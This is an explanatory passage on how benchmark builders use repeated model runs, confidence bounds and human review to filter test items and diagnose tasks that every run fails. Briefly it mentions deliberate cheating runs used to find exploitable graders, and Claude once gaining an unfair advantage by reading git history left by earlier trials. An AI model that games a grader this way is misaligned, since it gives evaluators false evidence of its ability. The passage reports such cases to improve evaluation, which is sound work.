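# Filtering benchmark items with repeated model runs and human review

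## How repeated runs are used to select benchmark items

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models and track progress over time. Benchmark builders usually draft or collect far more tasks than they publish. One common way to choose among them is to have a model attempt each task several times and record how often it succeeds. Tasks that the model always solves are probably too easy to tell strong models apart, while those it never solves may be either very hard or broken. Builders drop some of these tasks and send others to human experts, who judge whether each task is solvable, fairly marked and hard in the way its author intended.

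Repeated runs are expensive. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audits the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It counts 28,801 attempts over 639 scored tasks, at a logged cost of $105,933, or about $166 a task. Builders accept the expense because they can learn little about the next models from a benchmark that current models already solve.

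### Items, runs and pass rates

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its instructions, any environment the model works in, and its grader. The grader, which may be a set of tests, an answer key or a rubric, marks each attempt as passed or failed.

The instruction for a small coding item might be to extend a function, `parse_duration`, so that it converts strings such as "1h30m" to seconds, without changing how it handles strings such as "45s". The environment is a container, an isolated copy of a small computer system, with Python and one source file. The grader consists of six tests that the model cannot see. Four check the new behaviour and two check that the old behaviour still works. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real changes to a system for serving AI models, uses the standard names for these, which are fail-to-pass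 tests for behaviour that is missing at the start and pass-to-pass tests for behaviour that already works. The item's author also writes a reference solution, here perhaps ten lines of code, to check that the grader accepts at least one correct solution.

A run, or rollout, is one complete and independent attempt. The model starts in a fresh container, reads the instruction, edits the file and stops, and the grader then marks the result. The AI company Anthropic calls this a trial, and explains that evaluations use several because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If the model passes five runs out of eight, its observed pass rate is 0.625. This is an estimate of its true pass rate, the share of runs it would pass if it tried the item a very large number of times under the same conditions.

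An item is all-pass if the model passes it in all eight runs, all-fail if it passes in none, and mixed otherwise. These labels depend on the model and the setup as well as the item. For example, in *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight runs. When the model called its tools one at a time, that share fell from 95 to 42 percent as the amount of data in the environment grew, so most tasks were all-fail at the largest size. When the model called the same tools from programs it wrote, the share stayed above 90 percent at every size.

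An item that every run fails may be very difficult or infeasible, and its pass rate is zero either way. An item is feasible if a correct solution can be reached from what the item provides and the grader will accept that solution. Difficulty is how much skill or effort a feasible item requires.

### From draft to published item

Most pipelines begin with the same two controls, before any model attempts the item. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call them the oracle run and the nop run. In an oracle run, the builder submits the reference solution, and the grader must accept it. In a nop run, the builder submits nothing, and the grader must reject it. For the duration item, this means the untouched file should fail all four tests of new behaviour and pass both tests of old behaviour. Williams and colleagues set the same condition for their own tasks. Some builders go further. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026),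 a benchmark of long sequences of calls to web services, admits a task only after self-tests of the grader and a check of the reference solution in the same software that the models will use.

Both controls take few resources to run, but they prove little. A successful oracle run shows only that the grader accepts one particular solution. Suppose that one of the six hidden tests expects an error message for the input "abc", which the instruction never mentions. The author's solution happens to raise that error, so the oracle run passes. A model that returns an empty value instead will fail in every run, although it did everything the instruction required. The nop run rules out only a grader that passes a submission with no work in it.

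Builders then run models on the items repeatedly. The number of runs varies widely. Some builders use three or eight runs of one model, while the Terminal-Bench 3 record holds 21,219 ordinary agent runs, about 33 for each scored task. That record also holds 4,668 runs in which the agent was told to pass by any available means, so that builders could see which cheats might pass the grader. Terminal-Bench describes these cheating runs as a regular part of its review, alongside the ordinary runs and the oracle runs.

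The builder sorts the items by outcome and sends some or all of them to reviewers. Human review usually comes after the automated runs because expert time costs more than machine time. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of coding tasks, has four layers of review in order of cost, and its human reviewers see only the tasks that pass the automated checks. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much written guidance helps agents, pass rates are one piece of evidence among several. Reviewers write a report on each task with the result of the oracle run, the agents' pass rates and an analysis of failures, then approve the task, require major changes or reject it. Of 400 submissions, 87 were accepted.

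Filtering also involves substantial repair. In one review of 54 candidates, Williams and colleagues found 27 whose graders needed changes, and 23 of the 53 tasks in the finished benchmark were revised as a result of that review. They also replaced 17 candidates that were too broad with narrower ones. Li and colleagues automated repair with a program that responds to a failed reference solution by revising the environment, tools, instruction or grader until the solution passes. This guarantees that the grader and the reference solution agree, but not that either is right. An independent agent then audits each task for consistency.

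A repaired item needs new evidence. If the missing sentence about errors is added to the duration item, for example, the eight earlier runs apply only to the old version. Terminal-Bench has made this a versioning rule for its published set. A change to the prompt, the data or the agent's resources requires new runs, but if only the grader changes, the old runs just need to be regraded.

The number of candidates a pipeline loses, and the stage at which it loses them, depend as much on the builder's budget as on the items. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) automatically made command-line items from recordings that developers had posted on asciinema, a site for sharing terminal sessions. A first screen removed 88 percent of the 80,870 recordings, leaving 9,492. It removed about 37 percent of the original recordings because they were trivial or contained private or unsafe material,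 about 27 percent because they involved full-screen or graphical programs, and about 8 percent because a language model scored them as aimless. Chu and colleagues also excluded recordings that no container could reproduce, which may account for much of the rest.

Next, a coding agent tried to rebuild the software environment behind each recording and replay the reference solution in it. It succeeded for 5,035 recordings. In more than 90 percent of the failures, the agent ran out of turns or money or hit errors in the surrounding software. Common obstacles such as missing downloads caused under 2 percent. The final automatic stage combined an oracle run and a nop run with runs of deliberately incomplete solutions, each of which had to fail at least one test. This stage left 1,530 items. About 61 percent of the candidates lost here had no workable solution or no workable check, and about 37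 percent hit a cost limit. Many of the missing candidates were therefore dropped because they exceeded a budget, before they had failed any test of quality.

The team picked a subset of 200 items for variety and for longer command sequences, and four of the authors checked them by hand. The team didn't use models' pass rates to select items at any stage. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved only 62.5 percent of the 200, so a builder can make a hard benchmark without selecting items that models fail.

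### The rules that builders apply

Benchmark builders who select tasks by pass rate use different rules. For *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks to compare 42 models as agents. They first removed candidates for which they could not define both a reliable grader and a clear required output. They then ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, three times on each single-step task and removed every task that it solved all three times. Where a source benchmark labelled its tasks by difficulty, they kept only the medium and hard ones. They set no rule for removing tasks that the model failed all three times, so those tasks stayed in.

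This is a light filter. Qwen3.5-27B was also among the 42 models in the final comparison, where it averaged 85.8 percent on the single-step text tasks, even though the rule had removed the ones it reliably solved. Even a task it had solved in two of the three filtering runs would suggest a success rate of only about 67 percent. The gap probably comes from chance in those runs, partial credit in the final scoring, or some difference in setup.

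Li and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro eight times on each task at each of four environment sizes, for a total of 32 runs per task. They kept a task only if its pass rate at every size was above 0 and below 0.8, which means between one and six passes out of eight. They used the 215 remaining tasks to train two small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and evaluated those models on four separate benchmarks.

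Williams and colleagues excluded 28 candidates because agents solved them too often. Under an early rule applied to only part of the pool, they also excluded 13 candidates that no agent had solved, though they note that this did not establish that the tasks were invalid. They later changed their approach, and for the tasks in the finished benchmark, a lack of passes only prompted a closer look.

| Rule | Model | Runs per item | Threshold | All-pass | Mixed | All-fail |
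|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (testing) | Qwen3.5-27B | 3, on single-step tasks only | 3 passes of 3 | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Li and colleagues (training) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 at each of 4 environment sizes | Above 0 and below 0.8 at every size | Drop | Keep with 1 to 6 passes, drop with 7 | Drop |
| Williams and colleagues (testing) | Several agents | All attempts on record at the time | High solve rate, or no passes | Drop as too easy | Keep unless the solve rate is high | Send to review; an early rule dropped 13 |

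A grader that gives a continuous score needs a different kind of threshold. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) rejected an engineering task when a frontier agent's average score over three attempts came two-thirds of the way from the starting baseline to the estimated ceiling.

The phrase "filtered by pass rate" also doesn't specify whether one model or several made the runs. Five passes out of eight on the duration item could mean that one model, run eight times, can solve the item but often fails. It could also mean that five of eight models solved it in their only run, in which case the three that failed might never solve it or might have had a bad run, and a single attempt is not enough to tell which. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, both selected items with a panel, a group of filter models whose results the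 builder combines. Filtering with one model makes the benchmark reflect that model's particular weaknesses, while a panel with one run each mixes real differences between models with luck. To limit both problems, a builder with enough budget runs several models several times each.

A rule can also flag items for human review without removing them. Nine of the 53 tasks in SWE-Serve had no successful attempt when Williams and colleagues assessed them. Reviewers examined the instructions, tests, attempted solutions and execution records of all nine before accepting the lack of successes as a sign of difficulty. Agents later solved four of these tasks, which a deletion rule at the same threshold would have removed. Flagging takes reviewers' time, but a benchmark can even rely mainly on human review, as SWE-bench Verified did with its annotators in 2024.

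### Two origins

Researchers were selecting test items by model failure before the current generation of agents. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the early methods, called adversarial filtering, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. For SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, a language model wrote wrong answer options. Classifiers then picked out the options that were easy to recognise as wrong so that they could be replaced with harder ones, while the questions stayed the same.

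AFLite, from 2020, removes whole examples instead. It uses a language model to turn each example into a list of numbers, then splits the data at random many times. For each split, it trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. An example's predictability score is the share of classifiers that predicted its label correctly, counting only those that didn't train on it. AFLite removes the most predictable examples above a threshold and repeats the procedure on what remains, until few are left to remove or the set reaches its target size. The score is a close precursor of the pass rate, but it uses many weak classifiers in place of many runs.

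Adversarial NLI, also from 2020, used a model earlier in the process, while people were writing the examples. The model answered each example of logical inference immediately, and the writers had an incentive to find ones it got wrong.

All of these methods aimed to remove examples that were easy for models. AFLite does not remove examples for being too hard to predict, and neither does the rule in OmniStepBench. Phang and colleagues warned early on that this approach has a drawback when the filtered set is used as a test, because AFLite kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels human annotators disagreed on.

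The habit of removing both ends has a separate source in reinforcement learning, the form of training in which a model makes attempts and receives rewards for good ones. In a widespread variant, group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training compares the answers with one another. If answer *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

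Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For example, a model might give 16 answers to a prompt, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If four are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

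*DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, turned this observation into a procedure called dynamic sampling. As training went on, the model got more prompts right on every attempt, so each batch contained fewer useful ones. Dynamic sampling draws extra prompts and discards those whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full. When the researchers added this to their other changes, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 percent.

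The procedure has critics even within training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed number of answers per prompt, hard prompts mostly produce all-wrong groups and are dropped, which narrows training to medium-difficulty problems. It proposes generating more answers for hard prompts instead. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that narrower filters generally helped, most of all on hard benchmarks. But on the easiest level of one mathematics test, accuracy was 88.4 percent when training kept every prompt with a pass rate between 0 and 1, and 83.7 percent when it kept only those between 0.3 and 0.7.

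### Why the reason for training does not hold for testing

The training formula gives zero when a model's attempts all get the same result, because it compares those attempts only with each other. A test compares models with each other, or one model with a fixed standard, so an item can be very useful even if each model's result never varies between runs. If model A fails the duration item in all eight runs and model B passes it in all eight, neither can learn from it under group relative optimization, but it separates the two models as clearly as a test item can. A builder who used A as the filter model and dropped every item that A always passed or always failed would delete it. An item that both models pass half the time would give each of them plenty to learn from but would not help distinguish them.

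Discards also last for different lengths of time. In DAPO, a prompt with a uniform group is left out of one batch but stays in the collection. Because the model changes as it trains, the prompt may produce a mixed group the next time it comes up. ProgAgent differs in that another model fixes its task list before training starts. Deleting an item from a benchmark affects every model tested later, including those that do not exist yet. If an item that all current models fail is sound, it is the kind of item that would show improvement in later models.

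Benchmark builders have different reasons for dropping items at the two extremes. They may retire an item that every strong model passes every time because it costs money to run and no longer separates those models, as Terminal-Bench did with its saturated tasks in version 4.0. An item that every model fails every time may be broken, but to confirm that, someone has to examine its instruction, environment and grader.

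## How much a run of passes or failures proves

A builder may drop an item or send it to a reviewer because a model failed it eight times in a row. Those eight failures limit how high the model's pass rate on that item can be in that setup, but the limit is looser than most people would guess.

### The arithmetic of a streak

Suppose a model has a true pass rate p on the duration item, and that the result of one run has no effect on the next. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all k runs fail is

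P(all fail) = (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all k runs pass is

P(all pass) = p^k.

A model that solves an item half the time will pass three runs in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. OmniStepBench drops every task that its filter model solved in all three runs, so this rule would remove about one in eight of the tasks that the model solves only half the time.

A builder who has seen k failures needs to reason in the other direction, from the streak to the rates that could have produced it. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which such a streak would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. To find it, set (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

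upper bound after k failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If a model fails an item in all eight runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its true pass rate is 31 percent, because 0.05^(1/8) is about 0.69. A model with a true pass rate of 30 percent would still fail all eight runs about 6 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent cutoff, so the builder can't rule that rate out. To rule out a true pass rate of 5 percent, the builder needs enough runs, k, that 0.95^k is below 0.05. That means k must exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is 58.4, so it takes 59 runs without a pass. For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper bound.

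The bound for an all-pass item is the mirror image. After k passes, the lower bound on the true pass rate is 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs | Upper bound on pass rate if all fail | Lower bound on pass rate if all pass | Chance that an item with a true rate of 10% fails every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% | 73% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% | 43% |
| 16 | 17% | 83% | 19% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 91.1% | 3.4% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 95.05% | 0.2% |
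| 64 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 0.1% |

Mixed results also leave the true pass rate uncertain. After five passes in eight runs, its two-sided 95 percent confidence interval is about 24 to 91 percent.

The probability that an item is broken also depends on the mix of items in the original pool, so none of these figures gives it. If a pool has 20 broken items and 100 sound ones that the model solves one time in ten, the items that fail all of the first eight runs will include the 20 broken ones and about 43 sound ones, so about two-thirds of them are sound. After 59 runs, there is about an 82 percent chance that only the broken items have failed every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many trials, the task is usually broken, and gives 100 trials as its example. A hundred failures put the upper bound on the solve rate at 3 percent,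 but the advice doesn't carry over to a filter with only eight runs.

One pass shows that the true pass rate is above zero, but no number of failures can show that it is exactly zero. A pass also shows that the grader accepts something the model can produce, although the accepted work may still be wrong.

### What happened to one agent's failures

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, followed up on a large set of all-fail items. The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to work on issues from public Python repositories. Nguyen ran the unchanged agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs. It solved 10 tasks every time and 35 some of the time, and it never solved the other 83.

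Two modified versions of the agent each ran four times on each of these 83 tasks. Together they solved 7 tasks, with 10 passes in 664 runs. The other 76 tasks went unsolved in all 16 runs. Nguyen does not credit the modifications with the seven new tasks, because a task that an agent solves one time in ten stays unsolved in eight runs 43 percent of the time. An unchanged agent would also pass a few such tasks in later runs.

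If each of the 83 tasks had a true solve rate of 10 percent, the eight extra runs should have solved about 47 of them at least once, but they solved seven. Most of the tasks must therefore have rates well below 10 percent for agents like these, even though eight failures can't establish that for any single task.

A small agent's very low success rate on a task doesn't establish whether the task is feasible. Nguyen also had results on 26 tasks from the small agent, with six runs per task, and from agents built on a larger Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, with four runs per task. The small agent solved 5 tasks at least once, and the larger model's agents solved those 5 and 6 more. For those 6 additional tasks, four runs of the larger model were probably more informative about feasibility than more runs of the small agent would have been.

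### Runs that share a cause

The formulas above hold only if the runs are independent. The eight runs of the duration item may all start within the same few minutes, on the same server, through the same connection to the model. Let q be the probability that an outage makes the whole batch fail. The probability of eight failures is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^8.

A model that solves the item half the time has a 0.4 percent chance, (1 − p)^8, of failing all eight runs. If 2 percent of batches hit an outage that makes every run fail, that chance rises to 2.4 percent, and outages cause most all-fail results for such items. Adding runs to the same batch can't bring the chance below 2 percent. Splitting the runs between two days can, because outages alone would then produce an all-fail result only if they hit both batches.

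Anthropic lists other shared causes, such as leftover files, cached data and low memory, and recommends starting every trial in a clean environment. Shared state can produce passes as well as failures. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier trials. When later trials pass by copying an earlier success, the whole streak is evidence of only one success.

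Other shared causes are part of the setup, and they change the true pass rate. If a model needs three hours for an item and the limit is two, it will fail every run. The bound on its pass rate is then correct, but it applies only under that limit. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than usual, then chose new settings, including an eight-hour limit for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never reach that limit.

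The sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, but setting it to zero doesn't make repeated runs unnecessary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each setup ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores still varied from run to run at temperature zero, partly because the software that serves the models doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same order. Small differences early in a run then grew into different solutions. The temperature also changed what the runs measured. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero.

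### Models that fail alike

Running several models to get around these problems provides less evidence than the total number of runs suggests, because repeated runs of one model are not independent. *APIFlow-Bench* ran 19 models five times each, and on some tasks all 95 runs failed. If those runs were independent and shared one pass rate, the upper bound on that rate would be 3.1 percent. *APIFlow-Bench* instead counts each model as one unit, which gives a bound of 14.6 percent. This bound applies to a different quantity, the probability that a model of this kind would pass the task at least once in five runs.

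Even 19 may overcount the independent units, because the models come from only about seven separate training pipelines. With seven units, the bound is 34.8 percent, looser than the 31 percent from eight failed runs of a single model. The builders therefore use the result only to flag tasks for investigation. The zero-pass threshold also missed a task with the same suspected fault as the flagged ones, because one of that task's 95 runs passed.

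There is good evidence that models fail alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. On a larger leaderboard, agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for benchmark builders, who want to use strong models as filters.

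Kim and colleagues measured how similar two models' mistakes are, but not how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026) measured the latter in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, giving 330 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1 percent. The 5.2 percent estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems (95 percent interval: 3.0 to 8.1 percent), but it suggests that the whole panel is affected at once by something that comparing pairs would not reveal. A wrong answer key would have this effect, since every model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. So would a problem that is too hard for all current models.

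### When the grader varies

So far, all the randomness has come from the model and its environment. Graders can vary as well. Let c be the probability that the model produces a correct solution, a the probability that the grader accepts a correct solution, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The pass rate is then

p = ca + (1 − c)b.

Repeated runs estimate p but cannot separate the three parts. Suppose one test in the duration item sometimes times out on a busy machine, so the grader accepts correct code only two-thirds of the time. A model that solves the item in every run will have a pass rate of 67 percent, and eight runs will give a mixed result 96 percent of the time. A filter that keeps mixed items will usually keep this one, and the item will appear moderately difficult even though the model solves it every time.

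To detect this, one can save the model's final work from each run and grade it several times. The model isn't run again, so any change in the verdict must come from the grader or the machine it runs on. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,929 saved patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. Each patch was graded three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. The 11,574 gradings took about 69 hours of machine time, or 21 seconds each, which is far less machine time than running an agent again would take.

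Only two patches, both for the same task, got different verdicts across repeats. Another 23 got the same verdict in all six repeats, but it was the opposite of the archived one. Nine of these were for tasks whose tests needed a web address that the sealed-off containers couldn't reach. For seven, the list of required tests had changed since the original run. The researchers found no cause for the last seven, and those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images also changed the majority verdict on 16 patches. Regrading on one machine would have missed nearly all of this, so a builder should repeat some gradings on a different machine and on a different day.

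If a grader rejects correct work one time in twenty, grading a correct solution three times has only a 14 percent chance of exposing the problem, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes 59 gradings. The single oracle run that most pipelines perform has a 5 percent chance. Ding and colleagues ran one task's reference solution three times under normal conditions, and it failed once because of an intermittent crash. They also mention a training pipeline that retries a failing reference solution up to ten times, which would let through a grader that only sometimes rejects correct work.

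Unstable graders may be uncommon in carefully prepared sets. Nguyen repeated 1,016 control gradings on other machines or with other versions of the software, and no verdict changed. But those controls used only reference solutions and empty submissions, and a model's code can exercise a test in ways that neither does. Language-model graders need more repeats, since Anthropic lists inconsistent verdicts among their weaknesses.

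Steady scores can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose behaviour varied between repeats while its scores agreed closely, because the scorer gave the same score to quite different attempts. The agreement was evidence only of a stable scorer. Variation in scores is also hard to assign to one source. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five repeats of one setup gave slightly different totals, and 60.5 percent of the variance came from whether the work passed formal verification. The paper attributes this to the agent finishing the job in some repeats but not others. That is likely, but each repeat gave the verifier new work to check, so an unstable verifier would have added to the same figure.

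### Spending a fixed budget

Published advice on the number of runs usually concerns a benchmark's overall score, which needs fewer runs per item than a decision about a single item does. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that about nine runs per task are enough to detect a gain of 2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 for a gain of 1 point. These numbers are enough because luck on individual tasks largely cancels out across the benchmark's 500 tasks.

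Giving every item the same number of runs is wasteful for this purpose, because once an item has one pass and one failure, more runs can only refine its estimated rate. A builder with 200 items and money for 1,600 runs could run each item eight times, which would leave every all-fail item with an upper bound of 31 percent on its pass rate. If the builder instead starts with three runs each, 1,000 runs remain. If 40 items fail all three, each can have 25 more, and those that fail all 28 will have an upper bound of 10 percent. The formula still applies after the pause if the builder fixed the total in advance and counts the first three runs.

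The saving shrinks if both extremes get a second round. With 100 items at either end, each item would get only ten more runs, and the upper bound on the pass rate after 13 straight failures is 21 percent. Often, many items pass every run or fail every run. Based on figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview would fail all five of five runs on about 47 percent of SWE-bench Verified and pass all five on about 16 percent. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the shares would be about 24 and 49 percent. In *AgentLens*, a mid-range model passed 15 of 32 scenarios in all five runs and failed just one in all five. A builder who mainly fears deleting hard but sound items should use the second round to rerun the failures, preferably on a different day and machine.

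More models help when the builder wants to know whether the item is at fault, but the benefit falls off quickly. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among k models, whose errors have an average correlation ρ, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models judging text. At that correlation, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, the last four together add only 0.22, and no panel, however large, could exceed about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) found similarly that 21 judge setups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Both papers studied models as judges, so the figures may differ for models solving tasks. Chen's result suggests that average correlations understate how often a whole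 panel fails together.

Choosing models from different families is sensible, but they can still make the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims. With one way of reading the models' internal states, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related. These results favour giving all-fail items to the strongest other model available, as the larger Gemma model's six extra tasks also suggest.

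Each added model still needs several runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of agents on four research tasks, differences between setups explained 46.1 percent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts. The other 53.9 percent came from variation between repeated runs of the same setup. With only one run per model, chance would have accounted for more of the variation in a panel's scores than real differences.

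A reasonable plan is to run one filter model a few times on every item, regrade a sample of the saved work, and then give the items that failed every run to two or three strong models from different developers, with several runs each. Running each remaining item 59 times is rarely worth the money. At about $3.70 an attempt, the average in the Terminal-Bench 3 record, 59 runs would cost about $217 an item. The same amount would pay for an expert to read the instruction, the tests and a few of the failed attempts, and find out why the model fails.

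## Why a model fails an item every time

A model may fail the duration item in all eight runs because it can't write the parser, because the container crashes before the model has edited anything, or because a hidden test checks behaviour that isn't in the instruction. The pass rate is zero in every case, so the builder has to look for the cause in the run logs, the model's submitted work, the oracle and nop results, and the tests.

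### Five causes and the evidence for each

| Cause | How it could affect the duration item | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | The container can't start Python | Runs end in system errors, often before any real work |
| Broken reference solution | The author changed a test and forgot to update the solution | The oracle run fails |
| Missing information | A test expects an error for "abc", which the instruction doesn't mention | Finished work keeps failing the same check, and passes once someone adds the missing sentence |
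| Wrong key or over-strict tests | A test expects the text "5400" and rejects the number 5400 | An expert reads the rejected work and finds it correct |
| Real difficulty | The model mishandles an input that the instruction describes | The failures are genuine mistakes, and a stronger solver passes |

Infrastructure failures are usually the easiest to spot, and they are rare in simple question sets. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test of 18 models, sorted 5,823 failed runs by cause. Wrong answers accounted for 95 percent, refusals for 3 percent, answers cut off at the output limit for 2 percent, and errors in the testing software for 0.1 percent. Agent tasks involve containers, downloads and servers, so more can go wrong. For SWE-Serve, Williams and colleagues rerun an attempt if a fault in the model's connection, the hardware or the grading system prevented a valid score.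 If the agent ran out of time or its own patch crashed, they count the attempt as a failure.

The tests in a coding item don't compare the model's code with the reference solution, so a broken reference solution doesn't by itself make a model fail. But it leaves the builder with no example of code that passes the tests. The item may still be sound if the mistake is only in the reference solution, but it may be impossible to pass if the mistake is in the tests or the environment.

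The most direct way to check for missing information is to supply it and run the model again. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a "hint ladder" that adds information in small steps over repeated runs and holds everything else fixed. If a small hint reliably turns failures into passes, the model may have lacked context more than skill. The hints would need to state what the grader requires without explaining how to solve the item, which would make it easier.

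Reviewers have to read the models' answers to find over-strict grading. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) sorts flawed questions into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading issues. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". The question and the key both look fine, so a reviewer who reads only those will miss the problem.

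A strict test can also be right, provided that what it requires follows from the instruction. In SWE-Serve, 19 tasks include end-to-end tests, which start the real server and send it requests. Agents' patches pass 45.9 percent of the time on these tasks, and would pass 69.4 percent of the time if Williams and colleagues left the end-to-end tests out of the scoring. On one task, 16 of 33 patches failed only one test, because they couldn't serve the required model correctly. A user of that server would have run into the same fault, though a benchmark builder might suspect a test that rejected so many nearly finished patches.

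A model's mistakes can be evidence that an item is really difficult. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of the wrong runs came from misreading an image. In 40 percent of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such near misses suggest that the model understood the task and that the grader was right to mark the answer wrong. A pass from another model, or from a person who has seen only the instruction, is stronger evidence. Without such a pass, a builder can only rule out the other causes and treat the remaining items as probably hard.

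### Why selecting failures concentrates flaws

Suppose that a share b of the candidate items is broken in a way that makes every run fail, and that the model also fails every run on a share f of the sound items. Out of N candidates, bN broken items and (1 − b)fN sound ones will be all-fail. The broken share of the all-fail group is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)f).

In a pool of 1,000 items with b = 5 percent, 50 are broken and 950 are sound. If the model fails every run on 10 percent of the sound items, the all-fail group contains those 95 items and the 50 broken ones, so 34 percent of the group is broken. A better model might fail every run on only 2 percent of the sound items, or 19, which raises the broken share to 72 percent. If it fails every run on only 0.5 percent of the sound items, the broken share is 91 percent.

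The problem therefore gets worse as models improve, even if builders are as careful as before. Even if better checking before the model runs halves the share of broken items to 2.5 percent, 56 percent of the stronger model's all-fail group is still broken. Extra runs also raise the broken share, because each run gives the model another chance to solve a sound item and so remove it from the group. This helps a reviewer who then examines the remaining items, but it does harm if the builder publishes them as the hard part of the benchmark.

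Some broken items don't fail every time. A wrong key may match a model's own mistake, for example. If g is the share of broken items that are all-fail, the formula becomes

bg / (bg + (1 − b)f).

Selecting the items a model fails on every run raises the share of broken items when the model is more likely to fail every run on a broken item than on a sound one (g > f).

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured the overlap in models' results on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve of their main models answered 1,448 questions correctly, and all twelve missed 107. A model acting as auditor then checked the answer keys for faults, and a second review filtered its objections.

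| Group of questions | Questions audited | Objections kept | Share | Wrong or outdated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models correct | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% | 6 |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% | 19 |

Most of the objections concerned ambiguous questions or a second defensible answer. Plainly wrong or outdated answer keys affected 18 percent of the questions that every model missed, and about 1 percent of those that divided the leading models. The auditor was a language model, so it may share mistakes with the tested models, which would make the 61 percent too high. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the disputed questions for clinicians to check.

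### An audit of 125 all-fail tasks

The most detailed study of all-fail agent tasks is the September 2026 audit of the Terminal-Bench 3 production record by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues. They used a frozen copy of the record, so later repairs to the benchmark don't affect the results. The copy covers 1,081 pull requests (proposed changes that other contributors can discuss) and 639 scored tasks. It contains the ordinary and cheating runs, 1,605 oracle runs, 1,309 nop runs, the logs of each attempt, the reviewers' comments and the submitted files.

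About a fifth of the scored tasks, 125 in all, had never been passed in an ordinary run. The audit checked each of these against a list of conditions in a fixed order and labelled it by the first condition it met.

| Label | Condition, in the order applied | Tasks | Suggested action |
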